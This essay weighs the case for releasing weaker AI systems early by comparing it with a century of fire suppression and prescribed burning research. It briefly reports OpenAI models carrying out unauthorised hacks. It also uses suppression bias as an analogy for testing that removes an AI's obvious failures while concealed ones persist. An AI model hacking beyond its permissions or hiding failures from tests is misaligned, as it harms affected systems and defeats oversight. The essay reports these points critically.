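# Does releasing weaker AI early build resilience or hidden risk? The claim tested against prescribed burning and fire suppression

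## What is the case for releasing weaker AI early, and why compare it with fire?

Iterative deployment means releasing increasingly capable AI systems to the public one at a time and learning from each before releasing the next. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defends it as a way to make AI safer as well as to get products to customers. The argument is that a society will cope better with strong systems if it has already lived with weak ones, suffered some small harms from them and fixed what went wrong. Such a society would be more resilient, meaning that its people and institutions would be better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm.

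Critics think early release may do the opposite, by spreading money, know-how and dependence on AI faster than anyone learns to manage them, while people mistake the absence of a disaster for evidence of safety. We can hardly settle this from the record of AI alone, since the public has had capable chatbots only since late 2022. Fire managers have worked for much longer with a similar claim, that small fires lit on purpose prevent catastrophic ones and that putting out every fire makes later fires worse. They have measured how well prescribed burning works and how often it goes wrong. Their results apply to AI only if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter to the claim.

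### The argument in its proponents' words

The main statement of the case is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. It contrasts two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, will arrive. In the discontinuous view, AI systems solve toy problems until one suddenly changes the world. People would learn little about that system from earlier ones, so they can only practise for it by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. In the continuous view, the first AGI is one in a series of increasingly useful systems, and people learn to make the next system safe by studying the current one. OpenAI says it used to hold the discontinuous view and now holds the continuous one, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

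That conclusion doesn't follow from continuity alone, because capability can rise smoothly and still rise faster than courts or hospital IT departments can adapt. OpenAI also grants that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It expects that some future models may carry unacceptable risks, and says it might then test them in controlled settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools the AI developed without releasing the AI itself.

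By September 2026, OpenAI also wanted limits imposed from outside. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on a model's capabilities, and for state laws until Congress acts.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the case more bluntly a month later. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, reports that he spoke during a summer in which OpenAI's models had carried out more than one unauthorised hack. When a Politico interviewer asked how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from that of its competitor Anthropic, Altman answered that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. He would not give those up for a guarantee of no major hacks and no scams,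 since he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI. Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*, reports that Altman said a lighter regulatory touch means accepting that "some bad things are going to happen as society figures out the resilience".

Altman would accept "bounded risks", the kind "that we understand", but not catastrophic ones, which for him include a serious loss of control to AI. To apply this distinction, a developer has to know before release which kind of risk a system poses, and with a new system often nobody knows yet. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, objected that a handful of "tech oligarchs" should not decide for everyone else which risks to accept.

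These statements run together four claims, and any of them could be true while the others fail.

- Learning: developers find out from real use what their own tests miss.
- Adaptation: institutions change their habits, rules and defences in the time that early release gives them.
- Continuity: steady release spares the world a sudden jump.
- Correction: small failures prompt people to fix what caused them.

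The argument about learning is the easiest to believe, since a large public will try things that no tester thought of. But lessons from one model may not hold for the next, and the public may also bear the risk while developers learn. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, who worries that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them.

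OpenAI speaks of giving society time to adapt, but whether society adapts depends on what other people do with that time. A bank or a school still has to notice the change, decide what to do and spend money on it. In SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, Altman predicts that "society and the model will evolve together", which requires both to change at roughly the same speed.

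Continuity can mean that capability grows smoothly inside the laboratories or that the public meets it in small steps, and only the second is partly a choice. Frequent release can prevent a capability overhang, a gap between what AI could already do and what has reached the public, but not a jump that happens in the laboratory. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, names several OpenAI systems that felt like breaks at the time, among them GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. Mowshowitz argues that usefulness can climb steadily while safety does not, because a precaution that works on one model may stop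 working on the next.

Altman's remark depends most on the assumption that failures lead to correction. Tolerating bad things can build resilience only if somebody then repairs the weakness that let them happen. People have to notice the failure, trace its cause and commit resources to the repair. If a failure has little consequence, people may instead conclude that failures are harmless.

### GPT-2 and the quarrel over what it taught

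OpenAI tried a cautious form of early release long before ChatGPT. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into non sequiturs. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI withheld it, citing the danger of malicious use, and released a version with 124 million parameters instead. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

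This was a staged release, which widens access to one system in steps, whereas iterative deployment moves from one system to the next. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the intervals between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) adds that OpenAI hoped to give society time to adapt, so adaptation was part of the case from the start.

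Researchers did learn things between releases. In August OpenAI reported work by researchers at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the samples, as a propagandist would. A later Cornell survey scored credibility out of ten: 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The last increase was small, and OpenAI gave that as a reason for releasing the full model. Here staged release worked as its defenders say it does, since nobody could have measured the difference between the steps without taking them one at a time, at least in private. Partners at the Middlebury Institute also showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies.

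By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. The same announcement describes a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. In August it had said that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If investigators cannot reliably recognise machine-written text, their failure to find it in spam or propaganda is weak evidence that it was not there.

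Other developers also affected the pace of release. Within six months the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. The staged release lasted as long as it did partly because other developers also held back. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, decided not to release the large version. A later attempt to limit access went worse. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI began in 2022 by offering its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the model's weights leaked 12 days later.

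In a 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 six years earlier to the discontinuous view, and described that caution as out of proportion to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, called this a rewriting of history. Nolan reports him saying that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learnt at each stage. Brundage also said that none of the caution was based on expecting a sudden leap to AGI.

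Some evidence supports OpenAI's account of the motive. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that a field hoping to build AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating them. That sounds like the rehearsal the 2025 statement describes. But a lab can rehearse for high stakes while expecting them to rise gradually, so Clark's remark doesn't refute Brundage's main point.

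Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. If people conclude from GPT-2 that caution was a mistake because nothing bad followed, then concern about the next model will look alarmist until someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and the rule will be "otherwise, just keep shipping". Mowshowitz similarly accepts that the guess that GPT-2 was harmless turned out right, but argues that the purpose of releasing it in steps was to test that guess while OpenAI could still stop. On this view, iterative deployment is worth having only "if you use it in part to figure out when to stop". Mowshowitz overstates OpenAI's control, though, in saying it could have turned GPT-2 off. The company had published the model's weights (its trained parameters), which anyone could download and no one could recall, so it could withhold only the next larger version.

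### What fire managers mean by their terms

Weather, terrain and fuel govern how a wildfire behaves, and people can do the most about fuel beforehand. Fuel is the live and dead vegetation available to burn, such as grass, fallen needles, shrubs, dead branches and whole trees. Fire severity is how much a fire changes or kills the vegetation, which is different from how much area it burns. One fire may spread along the ground across a whole valley and leave most of the large trees alive, while another kills nearly everything on a single hillside. Ranked by hectares burned, the first fire would be worse, even though it was less severe.

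Fire suppression means putting out wildfires, usually as soon as possible after they start. It protects whatever those fires would soon have reached, but the fuel it leaves unburned makes later fires harder to put out (the suppression paradox). Crews also put out mild fires most easily, so the fires that remain are disproportionately extreme (suppression bias).

In a prescribed burn, managers choose an area and deliberately set fire to it under written limits on weather, fuel and staffing. The permitted range of conditions is called the prescription, and the crew does not light the fire if the wind that day is outside it. The burn is meant to consume fuel at low severity, so that a later wildfire there has less to burn. However, the prescribed fire can itself escape control.

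### The analogy and its rival

People at OpenAI already compare AI with fire in another sense, as a general purpose technology. *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba's essay for the OpenAI Foundation, lists fire alongside the printing press, electricity and the internet. Fire burned down cities, and societies gradually answered with fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Their adaptation is encouraging, but cities learnt much of it from disasters. The pace is also a problem. Zaremba says that resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, while AI is moving in years, and concludes that protections "must be built alongside it". The Foundation says it is finalising more than $130 million in grants for such work, which suggests that its leaders do not expect release alone to build resilience.

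Prescribed burning is the closer comparison for iterative deployment, because in both cases somebody chooses a limited exposure now to avoid a worse one later. In its strongest form, the analogy assumes that powerful AI will arrive whatever one cautious company does, just as lightning will start fires whatever anyone decides. The groups that replicated GPT-2 within months suggest as much. The choice is then between facing the danger at a chosen time and strength and facing it at its worst. Fuel corresponds to the weaknesses that AI could exploit, such as unpatched software, payment systems that accept a familiar voice as proof of identity, and laws written without considering machines that act alone. Releasing a weak model exposes some of these weaknesses while the damage is still small, and people repair them, so the stronger model that follows has fewer to exploit. Keeping every model locked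 away corresponds to fire suppression, because the weaknesses remain, nobody gets any practice, and the first system to get out is a strong one.

Writers outside the AI companies have defended parts of this case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls attempts to keep AI out of the wrong hands "brittle" because they depend on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. In June 2026, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, a response to an advanced Anthropic model, warned that concentrating on access may draw money and political effort away from patching and better infrastructure. Both argue for building defences, but a government could pay for those without anyone releasing a model early.

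On the rival account, early release adds fuel instead of removing it. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a surge of use and spending across the field. It also brought OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. Making a model available can also help competitors imitate it, and the habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready spreads from one developer to the next. A burn leaves less to burn, whereas a release may leave more users who depend on AI, more money behind the next model and more people able to build one. The two accounts differ on what fuel stands for. Early release might reduce fuel in the sense of unrepaired weaknesses, but it adds to fuel in the sense of capability and dependence. Both kinds of fuel are real, and the amount of each can change in the same year.

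### Telling resilience from hidden risk

Hidden risk is a chance of serious harm that grows while visible incidents stay few or small. A society growing more resilient may also see few incidents, so we can't tell the two apart by a lack of incidents alone.

Some invented numbers show why. The number of visible incidents in a year is the number of attempts to cause harm, times the share that succeed, times the share of successes that anyone notices. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts with AI, 4% succeed and victims notice half of those. That is 40 successes and 20 visible incidents. The next year a better model comes out and attempts double to 2,000. If better defences cut the success rate to 2% and victims still notice half, there are again 40 successes and 20 visible incidents. But if the better model raises the success rate to 8% and makes the harm so hard to detect that victims notice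 only one success in eight, there are 160 successes and still 20 visible incidents. Anyone who counted only visible incidents would report no change in either case, though harm quadrupled in the second.

Incidents can also stay rare because the people most likely to cause harm do not yet have the means. In *Locked Down*, Leicht observes that the worst risks now seem to come from the most safety-conscious developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, because only they have the most dangerous models so far. Leicht does not conclude that spreading such models widely is safe, and expects bad actors and less secure developers to reach the same level in time.

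So the evidence has to concern how people fare against a threat of known strength. If resilience is growing, an attack that worked last year should do less damage when someone repeats it this year, and the time from first sign to repair should shorten. Defences built against one model should also partly work against a stronger one. Otherwise, people learn from each release only how to handle a system that will soon be obsolete. Signs of hidden risk would include near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck) that become more frequent or more dangerous, known weaknesses that remain unfixed, and a growing number of services that could not run without AI. Resilience and hidden risk can also grow at the same time in different places. Banks might become very good at stopping cloned-voice fraud in the same years that power companies start running their control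 rooms with systems nobody has tested under attack, and a single national score for resilience would hide the difference by averaging the two.

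## What did a century of putting out fires do?

The comparison with fire supports early AI release only if suppression made later fires worse. It did in the dry conifer forests of the American West. But it added little or no fuel in some shrublands and high mountain forests, and some Australian forests may become safer the longer they go without burning. Suppression also prevented a lot of fire, even in the places where it made later fires worse.

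### How the United States came to fight every fire

In August 1910 wildfires burned 3 million acres (1.2 million hectares) of Montana, Idaho and Washington in two days. Over 90 people died, 78 of them firefighters, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *The History of Wildland Firefighting*. Until then professional foresters had disagreed about whether to use fire or exclude it. After the fires, Congress doubled the Forest Service's budget. According to the Forest History Society's *U.S. Forest Service Fire Suppression*, the agency's leaders convinced themselves that enough men and equipment would have prevented the disaster, and three men who had fought the 1910 fires ran the agency from 1920 to 1938. The agency also opposed light burning, which many ranchers, farmers and timbermen favoured because it improved the land.

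For years, though, rangers still let some fires burn. Earl Loveridge, an assistant chief of the Forest Service, describes the older practice in *The Fire Suppression Policy of the U.S. Forest Service* (1944). Where the land seemed worth little, crews saved money by steering a fire towards more land of the same kind and waiting for the autumn rain. This worked tolerably in the wet years that ended around 1917. In the dry decades that followed, such fires often spread into valuable timber.

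The agency's southwestern region tried the alternative from 1926 to 1930, when its crews put out every fire as promptly as they could, without much regard to what the land was worth. The area burned fell from an average of 18,146 acres a year in the previous five years to 6,290, and spending on suppression fell slightly too, although fire conditions were worse in the later period. In April 1935 the agency's regional foresters and research directors voted unanimously to apply the same approach everywhere. The chief, Ferdinand Silcox, issued the order on 7 May. It called for "fast, energetic and thorough suppression of all fires in all locations" in possibly dangerous weather. Crews were to control each fire within the first work period or, failing that, by ten the next morning. If they missed that deadline, they were to aim for ten the morning after.

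Much of the workforce was seasonal, and each man had his own idea of which fires were dangerous. The foresters supported this 10 a.m. rule partly because they thought that letting the men decide would make them hesitate and give them an excuse for a slow attack. Loveridge recalls that William Greeley, an earlier chief, had watched sailors tap every link of an anchor chain each time it came up, even when they had tested it a few hours before. The captain told Greeley that no one should take chances with a chain the ship depended on.

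A rule without exceptions makes sense when mistakes do serious damage and judgement is poor. But Silcox predicted that costs and losses together would be lower "in the long run", and the southwestern trial could not test that. It lasted five years and measured area burned and money spent, so it could not have detected harm that takes decades to appear.

Research in the 1960s persuaded many managers that forests needed some fire. The National Park Service began letting some natural fires burn in 1968, according to Montana Free Press' *The Forest Service and fire*. The Forest Service adopted its first plan for managing wilderness fires in 1972, for the Selway-Bitterroot. Federal policy in 1995 and 2014 went further towards using wildfire to restore forests.

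AP's *'Full suppression'* (June 2026) called the Trump administration's policy of quickly putting out new wildfires a sharp reversal of a decades-long trend. The administration has not ruled out managed fire altogether. Richards (2026), in *Trump’s fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*, reports that Brian Fennessy, chief of the federal Wildland Fire Service, wants firefighters rather than land agencies to decide when a fire may burn.

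### A delayed effect and an immediate one

Suppression can make fires worse in two ways, which people often confuse. The older idea, called the suppression paradox, is that putting out fires now can make a later fire harder to fight. In ponderosa pine forests, scars on the trees show that low-intensity fires often burned along the ground, thinning the young growth and clearing dead needles and branches. Once crews began putting those fires out, this material built up.

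Suppression bias increases the proportion of fires that are extreme, immediately and without any build-up of fuel. Suppose lightning starts 100 fires in a season, 90 of them mild and 10 extreme. If crews put out 85 of the mild fires and one of the extreme ones, five mild and nine extreme fires remain. Extreme fires now make up nearly two-thirds of the total instead of a tenth, even though there is one fewer of them. Any filter that catches the easy cases first can have the same effect, including using tests to remove an AI system's obvious failures while leaving the concealed ones.

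Clearing fuel addresses the paradox but not the bias, which persists as long as crews put out mild fires more reliably than extreme ones. Reducing the bias requires letting more mild fires burn or getting better at stopping extreme ones.

### Kreider's simulated fires

The bias is hard to measure in the field because almost every landscape has had some suppression, which leaves no baseline for comparison. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe*, used a simulation instead. Each fire started on a random day in a 150-day season and had its own sequence of winds and fuel moisture. The model ran each fire under five policies, so the five runs differed only in suppression.

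Kreider and colleagues simulated five fire policies. Under one, crews did nothing. Under three others, they attacked every fire a set time after it started, which was four hours for moderate suppression, two for high and one for maximum. Under the fifth, called progressive suppression, crews made no early attack but later fought intense burning harder than mild burning. The team ran each policy with 1,000 ignitions, 25 levels of dryness and 40 repetitions, for a total of 5 million simulated fires. They then ran another 5 million in which they varied the amount of fuel and kept the average dryness the same.

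Kreider and colleagues scored severity on an index from zero for unburned land to three, and counted anything above 2.25 as high severity. Under maximum suppression, the share of each wildfire that burned at high severity was on average more than twice as large as with no suppression, and mean severity was 0.21 points higher. Without suppression, the climate would have to keep drying for about 102 years, at a rate taken from a high-emissions scenario, to produce the same rise in mean severity. In the runs that varied fuel, the rise was equivalent to about 102 years of fuel accumulation.

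Burning also became much more concentrated in a few large fires. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the area burned under maximum suppression, compared with 4% under no suppression. Long-term American records look much like the maximum-suppression scenario. Crews contain 97–99% of fires before they reach 121 hectares, and 1% of fires account for 98% of the area burned.

Progressive suppression did better than maximum suppression on every measure here, and usually a little better than leaving fires alone.

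| | No suppression | Maximum | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each fire burned at high severity | baseline | more than doubled | about 17% lower |
| Mean severity, on the index from 0 to 3 | baseline | 0.21 higher | 0.04 lower |
| Same change in severity from climate alone | none | 102 years of drying | 17 years of drying undone |
| Time for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 years | 14 years | 44 years |
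| Time for burned area to double as fuel accumulates | 94 years | 19 years | 133 years |

Burned area doubles faster under maximum suppression, but it does not exceed what would burn with no suppression. It starts much lower because crews stop nearly every fire in mild conditions. As conditions worsen, more fires become too intense to stop, and the area rises steeply. People used to very little fire then see it increase quickly, which is harder to adapt to than a slow rise from a higher level.

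The same goes for severity. In this model, suppression can only slow or stop a fire, so it can't add severe burning. But it removes a larger share of the mild burning than of the severe, which raises the average severity of what remains. Suppression still reduces the total, which matters more to a family whose house is in a fire's path. A forest may nevertheless be worse off if its plants depend on mild fires and those fires would have consumed its fuel. The bias can also reinforce itself through public opinion, because, as Kreider and colleagues point out, people who only experience fires at their worst are less likely to support letting any burn.

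The simulation leaves out the suppression paradox, since no fire affects the fuel available to the next. Kreider and colleagues therefore think they may have underestimated the harm suppression does. But the simulated crews never run short of people when several fires burn at once, which makes suppression look more effective than it is on the worst days. The simulation also assumes uniform fuel and includes no towns to protect.

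Progressive suppression is difficult in practice, partly because of towns. A manager who leaves a fire alone because it is burning gently has to guess what the wind will do for the rest of the season. The policy would also make low-level smoke more common, and it can work in fewer conditions as the climate dries. Foresters in 1935 said that fires left alone too often "will not stay put". Their experience counts against relying on the judgement of hurried crews, but it did not test progressive suppression, because the old herding policy sorted fires by the value of the land rather than by how fiercely they burned. The closest thing to real evidence comes from protected areas, where crews suppress less. Fires there tend to be less severe and more varied in their effects, as the model predicts, but protected areas differ from other land in more than their fire policy.

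### Suppression also worked

The National Interagency Fire Center credits suppression with cutting the area burned in the United States from 50 million acres in 1930 to about 3 million by 1966. The comparison exaggerates the trend because it starts at a peak, but the decline would still be large if measured from a more typical year.

A simulation of Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain, separates the effects of firefighting and weather more carefully. In *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, Brotons, Aquilué and colleagues (2013) calibrated their model on 1975–1988, when firefighting was weak. They then estimated how much land would have burned between 2000 and 2010, given the weather of those years, if firefighting had stayed weak. About 43,000 hectares actually burned, and more burned in all 100 simulations without suppression. Only runs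 in which crews stopped fires spreading at low to medium speed matched the record for the region as a whole.

Looking 20 years ahead, Brotons and colleagues found that strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89%, even when they assumed many more years of dangerous weather. A cheaper strategy, in which crews fought fires where recent burns had already removed the fuel, cut it by only 9–11%. Active suppression also reduced the share of burning that came from fires over 500 hectares, from 82–85% to 68–73%. This can be consistent with Kreider's finding that suppression concentrates burning in the largest fires, because the two studies used different measures. Kreider and colleagues ranked fires against one another, whereas Brotons and colleagues used a fixed size threshold, which good firefighting can keep a fire from reaching.

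Twenty years is a short time to look for the suppression paradox. The Catalan model also draws each year's potential burned area from past statistics, so accumulated fuel can make a fire faster and harder to control but can't increase the area that might burn. The north-east of the region was an exception. Wind drives more of the fires there, and the model could reproduce the record without any suppression.

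Recent American figures have the same timing problem. Schultz (2026), the chief of the Forest Service, told Congress in July that national forests had more fire starts in the 2025 fiscal year than in any year since 2016, yet the area burned was close to half the ten-year average. He attributed this to clear priorities. The following month, The Colorado Sun's *The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires* (2026) described the West's worst fire season in years. We can learn little about the policy from either year. Drought could explain the bad one, and anyone who believes in the suppression paradox would expect a good year at first. Schultz also told Congress that the agency was expanding prescribed fire and thinning, so it still accepts that fuel matters.

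### Chaparral, where people kept lighting fires

Chaparral is the dense evergreen shrubland that covers many hills in southern California. Its fires kill everything above ground, leaving no scarred tree trunks from which to reconstruct past fires, and researchers have disagreed for decades about what those fires were like.

Richard Minnich treated the border between California and Baja California as a natural experiment. Crews had fought fires on the Californian side since 1900. In Baja California, fire control was not official policy until the 1960s and was never very effective. *Wildland Fire Patch Dynamics in the Chaparral of Southern California* (Minnich and Chou, 1997) compared fires on the two sides from 1920 to 1971. On both sides, it took about 70 years for fire to burn an area equal to the whole landscape. But on the Mexican side many small fires left a fine patchwork of young and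 old brush, while suppression in California led to fewer and larger fires. If young brush resists burning, each small fire helps limit the spread of the next. That would make chaparral a very good example of the case for small fires now.

In *Reexamining Fire Suppression Impacts on Brushland Fire Regimes* (1999), Jon Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais examined records from nine Californian counties, going back to at least 1910, and found little sign of the change that Minnich's theory requires. The area burned had not declined significantly in any county, and average fire size had not grown in any. Los Angeles County recorded 357 fires up to 1950 and 1,392 between 1951 and 1997. Better reporting of small fires explains some of that increase, but the time needed to burn an area equal to all the county's brush also fell, from 44 years to 30. People started more fires as the population grew, and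 suppression did no more than offset them, so chaparral never had the long fire-free period in which fuel is supposed to build up.

Large fires also did not need old fuel. In the Santa Monica Mountains, near Los Angeles, brush only 11 to 20 years old made up 38% of what fires over 5,000 hectares burned in three decades. The dry autumn winds can exceed 100 kilometres an hour, and in those conditions fire spreads through brush of almost any age. Keeley and colleagues rejected the suppression paradox for chaparral but not for the conifer forests of the West, where crews had nearly excluded fire and left a demonstrably hazardous amount of fuel.

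In *Historic Fire Regime in Southern California Shrublands* (2001), Keeley and Fotheringham then criticised the border comparison itself. Minnich had presented his original 1983 map as showing fires from 1972 to 1980, but it included two enormous Californian fires from 1932 and 1970. To trace older fires in Mexico, he had relied on aerial photographs taken 16 to 18 years apart, and had not blind-tested whether he could recognise the edges of fires that old. The two sides of the border also differ in more than fire policy. Baja California has less rain, weaker autumn winds and more grazing, and people there light fires up to five times as often.

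Large fires also predate suppression. In *Large, high-intensity fire events in Southern California shrublands*, Keeley and Zedler (2009) concluded from more than 100 nineteenth-century newspaper reports that the Santiago Canyon Fire of 1889 was the largest in California's history as of 2009. They found no significant change over 130 years in how often fires exceeded 10,000 hectares. Four of the eight fires that had reached 50,000 hectares came in the previous five years. Those recent fires burned through brush of many different ages, and Keeley and Zedler thought extreme drought a more plausible cause than the one Minnich proposed.

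Keeley's side has the better argument about fuel, but Minnich's side has a stronger case about which fires suppression allows to spread. Minnich and Franco-Vizcaíno (2009), in *A probabilistic view of chaparral and forest fire regimes in southern California*, argued that by putting out fires in ordinary weather, crews restrict extensive burning to rare spells of extreme weather. Kreider and colleagues named this effect suppression bias 15 years later. It doesn't depend on old brush, and Keeley agrees that crews mostly catch fires that start in moderate weather while they are small. The size of the effect is less clear. The largest tenth of fires accounted for 75% of the burned area up to 1950 and 79% afterwards, a small change, though the records leave out many of the smallest fires.

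In chaparral, the more pressing danger is fire that comes too often and turns native shrubland into foreign grassland, and suppression helps prevent it. So in the comparison with AI, we can't infer that danger is building up just because someone has been suppressing small events. We would have to check that the small events became rarer and that their absence let a hazard accumulate.

### Forests where waiting adds little fuel, or removes it

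In 1988, fires burned about 570,000 hectares in and around Yellowstone National Park. About 25,000 firefighters protected most lives and buildings but could not stop the fires, which burned until snow fell in September. Many people blamed a century of fire suppression. This explanation was plausible. Romme and Despain (1989) note in *Historical Perspective* that from 1872 to 1972 the park's policy was to put out every fire.

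Researchers used tree rings and park files to compare Yellowstone's 1988 fires with the previous 350 years. Fires on a similar scale had swept the area around 1700, long before anyone tried to stop them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nature of Yellowstone's Fire*, the researchers concluded that such fires come every 200 to 300 years whatever people do, and that suppression had not caused the 1988 fires by letting fuel accumulate. Most of the park is high, cool lodgepole pine forest, where fuel builds up very slowly. The National Park Service says 80% of Yellowstone's forest fires occur in stands more than 250 years old. A century of suppression is short compared with that, and 1988 was the driest summer on the park's record. The fires nevertheless set back the policy of letting some fires burn, which was the main alternative to suppression, so Yellowstone became an argument against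 both.

Suppression made little difference in Yellowstone, but some Australian forests may become safer when left unburnt. They would be a better analogy for the cautious side of the AI debate, since waiting might also make things safer if engineers kept repairing software while a dangerous model stayed unreleased. After a fire, shrubs and saplings grow back densely and carry flames into the trees. As the forest ages, the taller plants shade out many of the others and the understorey thins. ANU Fenner School's *Coming of age* cites earlier research in which karri forest had 13 times fewer shrub stems 25 years after a fire, and jarrah forest kept only a quarter of its former understorey fuel after 50 years.

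Zylstra, Bradshaw and Lindenmayer (2022), in *Self-thinning forest understoreys reduce wildfire risk, even in a warming climate*, tested whether self-thinning affects wildfire, using 65 years of fire maps for about 528,000 hectares of south-western Australia. A forest was unlikely to burn again in the first five to seven years after a fire, but very likely to burn during the decades of regrowth that followed. The likelihood of burning fell some 43 to 56 years after the fire and kept falling. Across the country in the Australian Alps, Zylstra (2018) found that regrowing stands were between 1.5 and more than eight times as likely to burn as mature ones, depending on the type of forest.

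Miller and colleagues disputed the western result in *Comment on ‘Self-thinning forest understoreys reduce wildfire risk’* (2024). They pointed out that very little of the land had gone unburned for so long, and argued that with such small samples the method would show a decline in risk even if there was none, and mapping errors of one or two hectares could reverse the findings. In their view, the danger is lower for about six years after a fire and then higher for at least three decades, with no evidence that it falls later. They projected that ending active fire management would increase the area of wildfire by 25–65%.

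Zylstra's group replied in *Reply to Comment on ‘Self-thinning forest understoreys reduce wildfire risk’* (2024) that rounding errors can go up as well as down, so they would blur the pattern without creating one. The group then removed the small patches that Miller and colleagues had objected to, added new data and repeated the analysis with a better statistical method. The old forests came out even less flammable than in the original analysis. This is a good answer because it tests the objection directly, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that some stands have escaped fire for half a century because they grow in places that fire seldom reaches.

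The two sides agree that a recent fire gives a few years of protection, but they disagree about the decades after that, and so about what managers should do. If Miller and colleagues are right, stopping the burns would let wildfire increase, but if Zylstra's group is right, each burn gives about six years of safety and then causes several decades of dangerous regrowth. For forests that respond this way, Lindenmayer and Zylstra (2023), in *Identifying and managing disturbance-stimulated flammability in woody ecosystems*, recommend fewer deliberate burns, protecting young stands until they mature, and quickly detecting and suppressing fires in old ones.

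## How much do prescribed burns reduce later wildfire damage?

Prescribed burning should help most in the dry conifer forests of the American West, where fire suppression let fuel build up. Wildfires there do much less harm on ground that crews have recently burned. But most treated ground never meets a wildfire while the treatment still works, and a burn that no wildfire reaches adds smoke without preventing any. The estimated benefit therefore depends on whether we count only the treated areas that wildfires later reached or the whole landscape.

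### Where a wildfire reaches treated ground

The broadest evidence comes from a pooled analysis of western conifer forests, *Tamm review* (Davis, Peeler and colleagues, 2024). *Tamm review* found 220 publications and kept the 40 that had measured the severity of a real wildfire in both treated and untreated forest. These supplied 256 comparisons at 172 sites, from fires between 1994 and 2021.

Some of the studies measured severity by how high the flames had charred the trunks, others by how many trees died or how much the vegetation changed in satellite images. To put these measures on one scale, Davis and colleagues divided the severity in treated forest by the severity in untreated forest and averaged the logarithms of the ratios. If a wildfire scorched 50% of the tree crowns in an untreated stand and 19% in a treated one, the ratio would be 0.38, a 62% reduction. With logarithms, a halving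 and a doubling of severity cancel out in the average.

That 62% was the average reduction in severity where crews had only burned. Severity fell by 72% where they first thinned the forest, cutting out small trees and other growth that carries flames into the crowns, and then burned it. Thinning and then burning the cut material in piles also reduced severity by 62%. Thinning alone reduced it by 27%, which could be due to chance, and in 40% of those comparisons the thinned forest burned more severely than the untouched forest. Thinning machines leave branches and treetops on the ground, where they feed the next fire. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing fuel at ground level.

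These averages could be wrong in either direction. Crews may choose to burn without thinning in stands that were already fairly open, in which case some of the 62% is due to their choice of site. But Davis and colleagues also had to drop the 11 comparisons with the most successful treatments, where the treated ground had zero severity, because zero has no logarithm.

How well treatments work in bad weather also matters, because the fires that escape suppression burn mainly in those conditions. Davis and colleagues found no sign that treatments worked less well in hotter, drier or windier weather. However, few of the 40 studies were designed to test this, and some reported the weather for the whole fire rather than for the day it reached the treated area. Among studies that looked more closely, some found weaker effects in extreme weather and others did not.

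Kelp, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Recent Prescribed Burning and Land Management on Wildfire Burn Severity*, applied a single method to one extreme fire season. They used federal records to identify 186 places, averaging 55 acres (22 hectares), that crews had treated between October 2018 and May 2020 and that then burned in one of 14 wildfires in 2020. The records gave only a central point and an acreage for each treatment, so the team drew a circle of the right area around the point and used a surrounding ring of equal area as the untreated comparison. They sampled 1,000 random points in the circle and the ring, using satellite images from two weeks before and two weeks after each fire. This design is useful because the circle and the ring are adjacent, so they probably faced much the same fire.

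Severity was 16% lower in the circles than in the rings (95% confidence interval 7.6% to 24%). The 186 treatments included 60 that used only machines and 11 that were mostly chemical, which lowered the average reduction. Treatments that used fire reduced severity by 27%, while machine-only treatments reduced it by 7.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. To check the method, the team placed 100 imaginary treatments at random in each wildfire and measured their effect in the same way. The results centred on zero, and the effect of the real treatments was outside their range.

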